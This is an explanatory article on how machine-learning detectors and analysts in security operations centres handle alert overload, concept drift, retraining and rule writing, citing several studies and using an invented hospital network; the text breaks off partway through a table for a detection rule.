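# Adaptive AI in cybersecurity: how systems learn new attacks and how analysts keep control of priorities

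## Security operations and the threat models that run inside them

Adaptive AI in cybersecurity is software that updates what it treats as an attack when attackers change their methods. Most of it works inside a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Some organisations run their own SOC, and others pay an outside company that monitors many clients. The software collects records of activity and raises alerts, which are notices of possible attacks. Analysts then triage the alerts, deciding which to close, investigate or escalate, and in what order. Far more alerts arrive than people can read, so SOCs increasingly use software for triage as well as detection. This raises the question of how much control analysts keep, because a system that learns which activity looks dangerous also affects what they see.

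### From log entry to containment

In an invented hospital network, a billing clerk's account connects to the archive of medical scans at 02:14 on a weeknight from a computer in the physiotherapy department. The archive logs the time, account, source computer and action. So far this is only an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "event" for any observable occurrence involving computing assets, including ordinary logins and software updates.

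The log line goes to a security information and event management system, the central store where a SOC collects and searches records from its many tools. A detector, a rule or trained model that marks activity as suspicious, compares the login with the account's past behaviour. The account has never accessed the archive or been active at night, so the detector raises an alert and attaches a threat estimate of how likely the alert is to be a real attack.

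A tier 1 analyst picks it up. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes the three tiers in which SOCs commonly staff themselves: tier 1 does the first triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for threats that no tool has flagged. The tier 1 analyst looks for an innocent explanation. Billing staff sometimes work late at the end of the month, but not from physiotherapy, and the clerk's door badge shows no entry since the afternoon, so the analyst escalates. A tier 2 analyst finds that the physiotherapy computer ran an email attachment at 01:50 and that the clerk's account has since copied several hundred scans. This is now an incident in NIST's sense, because it jeopardises the confidentiality of information without lawful authority.

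Containment means acting to limit an attack. The SOC disables the clerk's account and isolates the physiotherapy computer. Emergency doctors are reading scans from the archive, so the SOC leaves it running, a decision that analysts could not make from the logs alone.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a November 2021 break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. At 03:42 the attacker reached a database through a username that had no password. The break-in itself triggered no alert. The first alert came at 03:44, when the compromised server began scanning outside machines, and the attack eventually set off 1,101 alerts. An analyst recognised the attack at 07:11 and cut the server off, almost three and a half hours after the first alert. A delay that long can cover most of an attack's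 duration. *SherAgent* (2026), which examined 596 alerts in detail, found that most attacks ended within four hours, although a few lasted more than a day and the longest ran for up to a month.

### Four forms of threat model

The hospital's detector could raise its alert only because something in it represented what an attack looks like. A threat model is whatever a system or team uses to represent which attacks are possible, likely and recognisable. Security engineers often reserve the term for a planning exercise, and NIST's glossary describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a system or a piece of data. The wider sense is more useful in a running SOC because four quite different things represent attacks there, and they change at different speeds.

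The oldest kind of threat model is a written analysis of likely attackers. At a hospital, for example, managers and security staff write down who might attack (extortion gangs, thieves of patient data, a dismissed employee), what each would want and how each might get in. People revise the document in meetings, often months apart or after something has gone wrong. In the older NIST model, a formal review after an incident fed improvements back into preparation. The guidance from Nelson and colleagues instead calls for sharing many lessons as soon as someone identifies them. Still, the document changes only when a person rewrites it, and it can't detect attacks by itself.

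Rules and signatures define in advance which patterns count as suspicious, such as a connection to an address that criminals use. Specialist vendors, open communities and the SOC's own engineers write them. The commercial SOC that Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues (2025) studied in *Ruling the Unruly* updated its ruleset every day from all three sources, though most revisions changed only a rule's descriptive data, not the conditions that trigger it. Engineers also remove or narrow rules that cause too much noise. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes narrowing, which permanently changes the rule, from triage, which deals only with the alerts the rule produces. If the hospital's engineers exclude the physiotherapy computers from a rule to silence one noisy device, the rule will produce no alert when a real attack starts on any of those computers.

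A trained detector learns from data what attacks or normal behaviour look like. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the early anomaly detectors, which learned what was normal for each user or computer and treated everything unusual as suspect. Other detectors learn from labels, the verdicts of malicious or benign that analysts record when they close cases. One model in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues updates in under a millisecond, while others wait until engineers retrain them to correct for drift, the change over time in attacks or normal activity that makes a trained detector less accurate. Engineers normally choose the model and the update schedule, but detectors learn from network activity and past verdicts, so a tired analyst's mistakes or an attacker's actions can affect what they learn. Axelsson had already listed, among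 the problems of anomaly detection, that an attacker might teach the system to treat the attacker's activities as normal.

The newest form of threat model is found in language-model agents, which are large language models that plan steps and use tools, here to investigate alerts. An agent's threat model sits in its instructions, any memory it keeps of earlier cases, the reference material it looks up, and what the underlying model learned in training. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that works as an apprentice to analysts. An engineer can change it by rewriting its instructions, connecting it to a store of documents, or training it further on worked examples or people's rankings of its answers. New instructions can take effect with the next alert, but further training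 takes longer because someone must first assemble the examples. Memory and reference material are harder to supervise, since a correction typed during one case or an edit to a shared document may change how the agent handles later cases, even if nobody meant to revise its threat model. The paper presents a plan and does not test it, so it shows how such agents could change but provides little evidence about whether the changes would improve them.

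An organisation usually has several of these forms, and they may not match. For example, the hospital's written analysis may list the theft of scans as a leading danger while no rule covers the archive.

### Base rates and the cost of attention

Suppose that the hospital network produces 1,000,000 events a day and that 100 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A day then looks like this:

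| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,999 benign events in the top row are false positives, and the single malicious event below them is a missed attack. Of the 10,098 alerts, 99 are real. Bayes' theorem gives the same result as a probability:

P(malicious | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

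At the hospital network's odds of one in 10,000, an alert from a detector that is "99% accurate" has slightly less than a 1% chance of being real. Most people guess far higher because they focus on the test's accuracy and neglect how rare the thing it detects is. Axelsson brought attention to this error, the base-rate fallacy, in intrusion detection research, using a medical example with the same odds. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

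Reducing false alerts raises the share of alerts that are real far more than catching more attacks does. If the hospital's detector caught all 100 malicious events, that share would rise only from 0.98% to 0.99%. If the detector wrongly flagged just 0.1% of benign events, there would be about 1,000 false alerts and 9% of all alerts would be real. At 0.01%, about half would be real. Axelsson's own scenario was harsher, with 20 malicious records in a million. He calculated that even with perfect detection, two-thirds of the alarms would be real only if no more than one benign record in 100,000 set off an alarm.

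Six analysts working eight hours each and spending ten minutes per alert could examine 288 alerts a day, about 3% of the queue. If they picked at random, they would find about three of the 99 real ones. The hospital would miss almost all the real threats even though its detector had flagged nearly every one. Triage is therefore the scarce resource, and what the SOC catches depends mainly on which 288 alerts its analysts open.

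The measured figures from the supercomputing centre are worse than the hospital's. Yang and colleagues counted an average of about 134,000 network alerts a day there between 2018 and 2020. In a later period the average was about 25,000, of which automatic blocking handled 44.9%, leaving nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. Of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period, 1,114, or about 0.01%, came from successful attacks. The dates imply that the break-in of November 2021 produced almost all of those, so the share of alerts is a poor guide to the number of attacks. This was a single research facility with an unusually open network, and its ratios may not carry over to a hospital, but given the arithmetic, very probably only a small share of a hospital's alerts would come from successful attacks too.

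"False positive" also covers both plain errors and benign triggers, which are alerts that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation in that organisation. For example, a hospital may knowingly keep an outdated program because an old scanner depends on it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that the practitioners interviewed attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers, and Yang and colleagues put 49% of the later alerts in that category. A detector would need information about what the organisation has decided to tolerate to remove these alerts, because closer analysis of the traffic would not provide it.

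Missed attacks are harder to count because they leave nothing in the queue. Four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against the alert data had produced no network alert that could reveal them. Triage adds more misses, especially when the system automatically closes an alert as benign without an analyst seeing it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) therefore scores language-model triage on three measures together: the share of attack alerts that the system wrongly dismisses, the share of all alerts that it sends to an analyst, and the share of its dismissals that are correct. No single measure is enough. At the hospital, a tool that closed all 10,098 alerts would be right about 99% of the time and take none of the analysts' time, but it would miss every attack the detector had found. According to Ndichu and colleagues, filters in production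 typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of real attacks. For the hospital, that still means losing up to two real alerts each day.

Long queues of mostly harmless alerts also wear analysts down. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue as the point when any of three quantities exceeds what the site can tolerate: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of benign alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. In the hospital, 97% of alerts already go without a decision. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts or skimming for those the tool rates as severe, and a careful attacker can hide among the alerts they skip.

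### Present practice and the division of control

Many studies propose ways to ease this burden, but few have been tested in working SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues, whose literature search closed in April 2026, sorted 87 core studies into four stages. Filtering removes alerts before analysts see them, triage ranks the rest, correlation joins related alerts into one incident, and generative tools summarise evidence and help with investigation. Only nine of the 87 studies used real SOC alert data or an operational deployment, and the reviewers were themselves involved in four of those nine, a conflict of interest they disclose. Only one study tested its method in more than one environment. In 55 of the studies, the software screens alerts without human feedback while it runs, but the reviewers conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.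 The one long field study of language models in their collection suggests a more modest use, in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, mainly to make sense of what they were looking at.

This suggests one division of control, in which the system revises its estimate of what is an attack and people state their priorities. Those priorities are the values they set on assets, harms and analyst time, and they determine what deserves attention first. Software can compare millions of events with past patterns, but Albanese and colleagues point out that mainstream security tools often lack the context that analysts weigh, such as which assets the business most needs to protect and which regulations it must meet. The hospital's system might rate a billing account alert as more likely to be real than an alert on its infusion pump controller. Staff could still reasonably open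 the pump alert first, because a stopped pump can kill someone.

It is much less certain whether the two halves stay apart in practice. The SOC that Teuwen and colleagues studied suppressed rules whose false positives outweighed the extra detection they might offer, which is a judgement about analysts' time as much as about attacks. A trained filter can make the same trade-off without anyone making that judgement. Suppose the hospital's filter learns from previously closed alerts that those about the scan archive are usually harmless, and stops showing most of them. The archive then gets less attention, although no one at the hospital has decided that it matters less. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to feed analysts' verdicts back into detector settings.

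## How trained detectors notice and learn new attacks

A trained detector goes out of date because its training examples stay fixed while attackers and the organisation's own software change. This can happen quickly. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a standard malware classifier on Windows programs from a single month and tested it on later months. Its F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of attacks the detector catches, and it reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

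Most research on this problem concerns malware, because researchers can assemble large dated collections of files, whereas SOCs rarely publish their alerts. Nearly all the measurements are therefore of software that classifies files as malicious or benign, and they apply only by analogy to a detector of suspicious logins.

### Kinds of drift

This loss of accuracy comes from drift, which can change either how activity looks or how likely it is to be malicious. Let x stand for the features that a detector measures, such as the hour of a login or the permissions that an app requests, and y for the true verdict. During the period the detector learned from, the features had a certain distribution, p(x), and each combination of them had a certain chance of being malicious, p(y|x). When the hospital buys new scanners, p(x) changes because the scanners add unfamiliar traffic, although none of it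 is an attack. When criminals adopt the same remote-support program as the hospital's technicians, p(y|x) changes because a connection through that program is no longer almost certain to be harmless.

In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) associate the first kind, virtual drift, mainly with updates to benign software and the second, real drift, with attackers changing their methods. They add that security researchers can rarely distinguish the two using a limited sample, so they usually call both concept drift.

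Drift can be abrupt, as when the hospital switches to a new records system overnight, or gradual, as when a gang alters its malicious attachment slightly every week. It can also recur, as when billing staff work late at the end of each month or an old malware family returns after a quiet year. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) describes abrupt drift as the easiest to detect, while gradual and recurring drift need methods that use earlier knowledge of the data and the model. A check that compares each week only with the week before can miss a gradual change, and a detector that discards old data has to relearn the month-end pattern every month.

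### How systems detect drift

Engineers can check a detector's performance most directly by comparing its classifications with the correct labels and looking for a rise in errors. Berruz Chungata and colleagues describe this approach as the more reliable one because it measures the loss of performance itself. But it needs labels, and for new malware these are generally missing when they are needed.

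Other checks use the data alone. In one method from the same study, a model learns the region that contains most of a batch of samples. Software then compares r, the ratio of samples outside the region to samples inside it, between that batch and the next. Suppose that 5 of the hospital's first 50 samples fall outside, so that r = 5/45, or 0.11. If 20 of the next 50 fall outside, r rises to 20/30, or 0.67. The difference of 0.56 exceeds any threshold an engineer would be likely to set, so the system reports drift and learns a new region from the newer batch.

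Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, group samples into clusters and measure how tidy the grouping is. For each sample, a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The silhouette coefficient is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 2 and b = 8, s is 0.75, so the sample is well inside its cluster. The method clusters consecutive pairs of batches and compares their average coefficients. If the average drops from 0.75 to 0.40, the samples no longer group as they did, and the features have probably changed.

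Both methods judge whole batches, but a system can also decide which individual cases deserve attention by measuring each one's distance from known examples. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the known data to a small set of main directions and measures a new sample's uncertainty by its angle to those directions. A sample at a large angle gets a high uncertainty score even if the rest of its batch is ordinary.

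### A software rollout and an intrusion

Suppose the hospital installs a new scan viewer on 200 computers. That night, computers that have never contacted the archive after dark use the viewer to fetch scans in bulk for the morning's clinics. The same night, an intruder with a stolen account uses the viewer on a pharmacy computer to copy scans. The program, the hour and the volume of data are equally new in both cases, so a distance measure gives both the same high score.

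The score is correct, because both kinds of activity differ from the past, but it doesn't show which one is an attack. If the rollout produces 1,990 unfamiliar connections and the intruder produces 10, only 0.5% of them are malicious. Treating all 2,000 as attacks would give analysts who can examine 288 alerts a day about a week's work. It would be worse to treat them all as harmless and retrain, because the detector would learn that copying scans at night is normal.

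Amalapuram and colleagues make the same criticism of anomaly detectors, which can fail when new malware resembles benign software that has changed. They also cite earlier work in which keeping up with changes in benign applications was enough to handle various kinds of malware. That can work as long as attacks differ from the new normal activity, but in the hospital's case the attacks resemble it.

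Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the traffic. The IT department's change record lists the 200 computers and the installation date, and the pharmacy computer isn't on it. If the intruder had used one of the listed computers, the record would explain why the viewer was there but not why that account was copying scans. An analyst would still have to find out whether the account's owner was at work.

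### The update cycle

An organisation that retrains its own detector repeats roughly the same six steps each time:

1. The current detector scores new events, and a drift check compares them with earlier ones.
2. Software or an engineer selects the cases that need labels, because nobody can label a million events a day.
3. Analysts investigate the selected cases and record verdicts. For a suspicious file they may use a sandbox, an isolated system that runs the file and logs its behaviour.
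4. Engineers retrain the detector, either from scratch on old and new examples together or by adjusting the existing model.
5. They test the new version on events that played no part in its training and compare its mistakes with those of the old one.
6. They release it, ideally to a few computers first.

The third step is the slowest because sandboxes have queues and few analysts can label malware. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that one analyst can review about 80 samples a day, while nearly 300,000 new pieces of Android malware appear each month. Reviewing all of them would take about 170 analysts working 22 days each. Antivirus companies may also need weeks to agree on the verdict for a new variant. If the hospital retrains its detector on the first of each month and a label takes three weeks, the detector may not learn from an attack first seen on 15 May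 until 1 July.

Early labels may also be wrong. Amalapuram and colleagues' system, SEED, therefore waits for a fixed period before it stores newly labelled samples for reuse in later training. The delay keeps some mistakes out of the training data, but it also makes the system slower to reinforce what it has learned about new attacks. Experiments often leave out this delay. In the August 2026 study by Berruz Chungata and colleagues, for example, the correct label for each training sample is available as soon as the model needs it.

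### Why the order of the test matters

The fifth step, if done wrong, can make almost any detector look good. A common method in machine learning is to shuffle all the examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. With three years of malware, shuffling puts some files from the third year in the training set and some from the first year in the test set. This inflates the detector's score, because it has trained on later variants of the attacks it is tested on, and a detector in use can't train on future attacks. A time-ordered test avoids this by training the detector only on earlier files and testing it on later ones.

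TESSERACT (2019), a framework for evaluating malware classifiers, made time-ordered testing a formal requirement, along with a realistic share of malware in the test data. Its dataset is still in use. Time-ordered tests need reliable dates, but Mishra and Stamp point out that few malware collections have them. Researchers usually don't know when a malicious file was created, so they use the date it was last modified or collected instead.

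Results in the ADAPT study varied widely between datasets. Alam and colleagues trained XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and left it unchanged over the test period. Its F1 score was 99.2% on Windows files from 2020. On Android apps from July 2020 to December 2021, described by a feature set called Drebin, it scored 44.9% and missed about two-thirds of the malware. Malware made up 46% of the Windows test files and 4% of the Android ones. Malicious events are even rarer in a hospital network, at one in 10,000, so a high score on the Windows dataset gives little assurance about what analysts would find in their queue.

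A detector's results also depend on how many years the test data covers. Chen and colleagues (2023) combined a neural network that groups malware by family with selective labelling by analysts, and later work treats their method as the one to beat. Haque and colleagues report that it scored 92.4% on a seven-year collection of Android apps but only 43% on LAMDA, which spans twelve years.

### Retraining on a schedule or on a trigger

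Methods of updating a detector differ in when they retrain it and where the labels come from. Organisations can combine methods, for example by retraining monthly on labels from both analysts and the model itself.

| Method | When the detector changes | Source of new labels | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | On a fixed schedule | Analysts or outside services | The schedule and the verdicts |
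| Drift-triggered retraining | When a drift score crosses a threshold | Analysts or outside services | The threshold and the verdicts |
| Active learning | Usually on a schedule | Analysts, for a few cases that software selects | The label budget and those verdicts |
| Pseudo-labelling | Usually on a schedule | The detector's own confident predictions | The first labels and the confidence threshold |

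Periodic retraining is simple but can waste effort in quiet periods and come late in busy ones. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested retraining only when drift is detected. They took 23,190 samples from five families of Android malware, sorted each family by date and divided it into batches of 50, with 30 samples for training and 20 for testing. A neural network trained only on the first batch averaged 82.5% accuracy over the whole period, and one retrained on every batch averaged 96.7%. Retraining only when the outlier ratio indicated drift gave 94.9% and avoided about 65% of the retraining. The clustering method was nearly as accurate but avoided only about 58%. Mishra and Stamp had earlier found that clustering-triggered retraining was generally within one percentage point of retraining on every batch.

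These figures probably overstate what a SOC would gain. The classifiers learned to tell malware families apart, which is a different task from telling malware from benign software. The researchers also tuned each model on its test samples, because the batches were too small to set any aside, and they describe the result as an upper bound. They picked representative settings for the drift checks from those that performed best in the same experiments, whereas an engineer at the hospital would have to choose a threshold before knowing how well it would work.

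With a trigger, the detector retrains when a change exceeds a threshold, so staff no longer decide each week whether to retrain it. That may be acceptable for routine changes. But if the threshold is high, a small change in traffic from the infusion pumps won't trigger retraining, even though staff might have wanted the detector to adapt to any change there.

### Choosing which cases analysts label

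In active learning, the system picks a few cases whose labels should improve it most and sends them to a person to label. Most labels improve a model very little. If a detector already gives a file a 99.9% chance of being harmless, a person's confirmation changes almost nothing, but a verdict on a file rated at 50% can change how the detector treats many similar files.

Alam and colleagues tested this on two collections of Android apps, Drebin and APIGraph, with a budget of 50 labels a month. Drebin had about 1,160 apps a month over 18 months, and APIGraph had about 2,860 a month over five and a half years. All three versions in the table used XGBoost.

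| How the system used 50 labels a month | Drebin: F1 | Drebin: malware missed | APIGraph: F1 | APIGraph: malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random apps | 62.5% | 47.7% | 79.2% | 24.2% |
| Most uncertain apps | 81.3% | 29.0% | 88.7% | 15.8% |
| Most uncertain apps, plus pseudo-labels for others | 81.7% | 27.8% | 89.4% | 9.6% |

Choosing the right 50 apps to label each month raised the Drebin score by almost 19 points, and adding the model's own labels (pseudo-labels) raised it by only another 0.4. On APIGraph, the pseudo-labels substantially reduced missed malware but more than doubled the false alarm rate, from 0.36% to 0.79%. The simpler model did better on both collections than the neural network of Chen and colleagues, which scored 68.5% on Drebin and 86.7% on APIGraph with the same number of labels. An analyst who labels 80 samples a day would need less than one working day a month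 to label 50, and few improvements in the literature take less analyst time.

SEED is designed for cases where much of the original training data is also unlabelled. It pairs each unlabelled sample with a suitable labelled one and trains the detector to represent the two alike. In later months, it sends analysts the samples that lie furthest from known data. Amalapuram and colleagues labelled 20% of the early data and tested SEED on the following seven months of Windows files and two years of Android apps. They used a score that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1, and averaged it over the test months. On the Windows files, SEED scored 0.810, against 0.613 for a version of Chen and colleagues' method adapted to partial labels. On the Android apps, SEED scored 0.855 and the adapted method 0.780, but the original method, given every early label, scored 0.879. On APIGraph, SEED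 was competitive but not clearly better. It has an advantage where malware families don't form the clear groups that the older method relies on.

In active learning, people still label the cases, but the system chooses which ones they see. It picks those that would be most useful to the model, which may not be the most important to the hospital. During the viewer rollout, SEED's distance rule could use up the month's whole labeling budget on harmless connections from the new software. It would also miss an attack that looks familiar and benign, since the detector would be confidently wrong about it. The hospital could reserve part of the budget for random cases and part for equipment that staff consider critical, though this would reduce average accuracy somewhat.

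### Detectors that label their own data

Pseudo-labelling lets a model update without new labels from an analyst. The model predicts a verdict for each new sample, keeps the predictions in which it is most confident, and trains on them as if they were true. This can work when change is gradual. A model that still classifies most of this month's files correctly can train on them to adjust to next month's, which may differ too much from the original training data for it to classify without that intermediate step.

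The danger is self-poisoning, in which a model trains on its own mistake and becomes more confident in it. Alam and colleagues describe DroidEvolver, an early system that updated five models using their joint verdicts. Its performance collapsed when later researchers tested it with realistic proportions of malware. A model's confidence is an imperfect safeguard against this. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neural networks are usually more confident when they are right, but that they also make some wrong predictions with very high confidence.

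MORPH treated the two verdicts differently. Malware authors try to look benign, while the makers of ordinary apps have no reason to look malicious. A doubtful "malware" verdict is therefore more likely to be correct than a doubtful "benign" one, and it is also more likely to concern a new variant from which the model could learn. ADAPT builds on this asymmetry with separate confidence thresholds that move as the data change:

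new threshold = λ × (average confidence this month) + (1 − λ) × (base threshold)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the threshold follows the current data. Suppose the base threshold for malware is 0.70 and λ is 0.5. If the model's average confidence in its malware verdicts is 0.80, the threshold becomes 0.75. If drift lowers that average to 0.66, the threshold falls to 0.68, and samples the model is less sure about enter the training data. ADAPT also trains on slightly altered copies of samples and on blends of two samples, which discourages overconfidence.

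Without new human labels, ADAPT raised XGBoost's F1 score on Drebin from 44.9% to 57.1% and a neural network's F1 score on APIGraph from 57.0% to 76.8%. Gains on two Windows datasets and one PDF dataset were about one percentage point or less, mostly because the models were already doing well without ADAPT. The best models reached 74.6% on Drebin and 89.0% on APIGraph when given every correct label at each update, so pseudo-labels recovered only part of the lost performance.

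A higher F1 can also come with more false alarms for analysts to check. XGBoost's F1 on APIGraph rose from 66.5% to 73.2%, but its false alarm rate more than doubled, from 0.97% to 2.26%. At the hospital's volume of benign events, the same rates would mean about 22,600 false alerts a day instead of 9,700. The base thresholds explain much of this. In the APIGraph experiments they were at least 0.96 for "benign" and at most 0.70 for "malware", which kept most disguised malware out of the benign examples but let ordinary apps into the malicious ones, increasingly so after four years. These settings came from an automatic search for the best results on earlier data. The balance between missed attacks and wasted analyst time depends on a hospital's priorities, so someone there should know that the search has set it.

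CITADEL combines pseudo-labels with active learning. It represents each Android app as a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission. For every unlabelled app, it makes one copy with about 1% of the features flipped and another with about 5% flipped. If the model is at least 95% confident in its prediction for the lightly altered copy, CITADEL uses that prediction as the label for the heavily altered one. If an app contains both a known sign of malware and a new one, and the heavier alteration removes the known sign, the model has to learn the new sign to classify that copy correctly. For human labelling, CITADEL picks apps near the boundary between malicious and benign, apps with low-confidence predictions and apps that lie far from earlier data.

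Haque and colleagues tested CITADEL on four Android collections with labels for 40% of the samples. It scored 93.5% on APIGraph, 82.7% on the collection assembled by Chen and colleagues, 77.7% on LAMDA and 44.9% on another twelve-year collection. The reported gains over earlier methods range from about one point on APIGraph to 13 or 14 on LAMDA. The method helps most with long drift, but it hasn't solved the problem, since it scored below 45% on one of the two longest tests. Most SOCs also couldn't label anywhere near 40% of their samples.

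### Detectors that need fewer updates

Another response is to choose features that are harder for attackers to change. Criminals can easily disguise the contents of a program file, but a program that encrypts a hospital's records still has to open and overwrite them. Saul and colleagues built Trident around such behaviour. They gave Google's large language model Gemini 3 Pro sandbox reports on 4,307 malware samples from one month, and it wrote 13,998 detection rules. They discarded every rule that failed to run properly, missed the sample it was based on, or flagged any of 7,006 benign programs from the same month. This left 8,648 rules, which they grouped by similarity into 2,396 behaviours.

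The researchers needed the check on benign programs to catch rules that would raise false alarms. In one case, the language model judged a harmless program malicious partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. A rule based on this behavior flagged 158 of the 7,006 benign programs, so the researchers could reject it. When the model judged 1,000 reports directly, it caught 96.2% of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the benign programs.

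The rule-based part of Trident classifies a program as benign if it matches no behaviours and as malicious if it matches more than six, and the language model judges those in between. The full system takes a majority vote among the rules, the language model and an ordinary classifier that examines the file's contents. Over the test months, it caught 96.4% of malware with a false alarm rate of 0.03%. The ordinary classifier alone caught 93.6% without updates and 95.8% with monthly updates, with false alarm rates of 0.10% and 0.08%. Trident's F1 score was the same after a year as at the start.

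That stability may be overstated, because the malware dates from 2019 and 2020 and Gemini 3 is several years newer. The model may have learned about those malware families from security reports published after the attacks. If so, sorting the files by date doesn't fully keep later knowledge out of the test. The rules that the model wrote from the first month's malware may be less affected by this problem than its direct verdicts. They also have the advantage that an analyst can read them and object to them. Apart from such review, Trident needs human judgement mainly for the first month's labels.

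### Software that chooses the update method

If each method suits different conditions, software might also choose among them. Rivas and Piplai (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained a defending agent by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives numerical rewards. The agent maintains a classifier of network traffic by observing its errors and several measures of how far new data differ from old, then picking one of four actions. The first is active learning, which needs a limited number of labels from analysts, and the second is pseudo-labelling, which needs almost no input from them. The other two are online learning and continual learning, which update the model from feedback that people have already curated.

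The agent earns 10 points whenever accuracy exceeds a target. Otherwise its reward is

−10r + 50 × (change in accuracy)

where r is the fraction of the training data that the update used. An update that uses 5% of the data and raises accuracy by two percentage points earns −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5. One that uses 20% for the same improvement earns −1.0. The agent therefore learns to be economical with data, but the formula contains no term for analysts' time. A thousand labels that took people two weeks cost the same as a thousand that the model produced itself. Accuracy is also a poor target for a SOC like the hospital's, where a detector that never raised an alert would score 99.99%.

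In a trial with four simulated attackers, each new attacker's unfamiliar strategy reduced the defending agent's average accuracy, and retraining brought it back to between 88% and 98%. The experiment used a public traffic dataset and no human analysts, so it doesn't show how well the agent would manage analysts' time. An organisation could include analyst hours in the agent's reward, but people would have to decide how many hours a given improvement is worth.

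### Updates that lose old attacks

A new version of a detector can be better on average and still miss attacks that the old one caught. Suppose the hospital keeps 1,000 malicious files from past incidents, and the old detector recognises 900 of them and the new one 930. The new version may recognise 70 files that the old one missed, but miss 40 that the old one caught. Anyone who reuses one of those 40 files, or something close to it, can now get past the detector.

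Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call this security regression. They count negative flips, the samples that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. In the hospital's example the negative flip rate is 40/1,000, or 4%, and the rate of positive flips, from wrong to right, is 7%. The usual measure, forgetting, is the fall in accuracy on old data. In the simple case where the previous version was the best so far, it equals the difference between the two rates:

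forgetting = negative flip rate − positive flip rate = 4% − 7% = −3%

Forgetting is negative here because the detector improved overall, so an engineer who looked only at that number would miss the samples it used to classify correctly and now gets wrong. These errors can appear because training reduces the total error over all samples, even if the detector loses one correct verdict while gaining two others.

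Ghiani and colleagues studied continual learning, in which a model learns from each new batch of data with little or no access to old data. One testing institute registers about 450,000 new malware samples a day, so full retraining soon becomes impractical for large security companies. Across three Android datasets, five continual learning methods and four detectors, updates caused the models to miss up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously detected. This happened even with methods designed to prevent forgetting.

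Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective. For each training sample, the penalty grows with the difference between the new model's output and the old model's, and it is weighted more heavily where the old model was right. The new model can still classify such a sample differently, but only if the change reduces errors elsewhere by enough to outweigh the penalty. This reduced regression by up to half, and detection remained competitive in most cases. A heavier penalty would preserve more of the old model's classifications, but it would also keep the detector closer to its earlier behaviour when attackers have changed their methods.

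Even at half the rate, each update loses some detections, so the hospital's engineers would still need to run the old and new versions on the same archive of past attacks before release. This would identify the 40 files that the old version detects and the new one misses. If most are nuisance adware, the engineers might release the update as it is. If three belong to the extortion gang that attacked a neighbouring hospital last winter, they could keep the old detector running alongside the new one, or write a rule to detect that gang's files before releasing the update.

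## How rules, threat intelligence and language-model agents are revised

A trained detector needs examples to learn a new attack, but people can often describe an attack that their own organisation has never seen. Security teams call these descriptions threat intelligence, which includes reports from security companies, government warnings and notes shared between hospitals. Engineers turn this intelligence into rules, increasingly with help from language models. Written corrections can be an even faster way to change the agents that investigate alerts.

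### From a report to a working rule

Suppose a neighbouring hospital reports that thieves logged in with a stolen staff password, copied thousands of medical scans overnight and sent them to an outside server. The report includes the server's internet address, which the invented hospital's engineers can block within minutes, but the thieves can rent another server just as quickly. Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* that clues of this kind soon lose their value, so analysts also need to extract the attackers' behaviour, which in this case is one account copying an unusual number of scans at night.

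The engineers next look up this behaviour in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups attackers' specific actions, called techniques, under the goals they serve, called tactics. Logging in with a stolen password belongs under the technique Valid Accounts, and copying the scans belongs under Data from Information Repositories. Engineers can use these shared names to find rules that others have written for the same technique and to check which techniques their own rules don't cover.

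Many SOCs write rules in Sigma, a format that software can translate into the query languages of different log systems. According to *Sigma-Hunter* (2026), a Sigma rule names the log source it needs and then sets out selections, filters and conditions. In plain words, the hospital's first draft looks like this:

| Part of the rule | First draft |
|---|---|
| Log source | The scan archive's access log |
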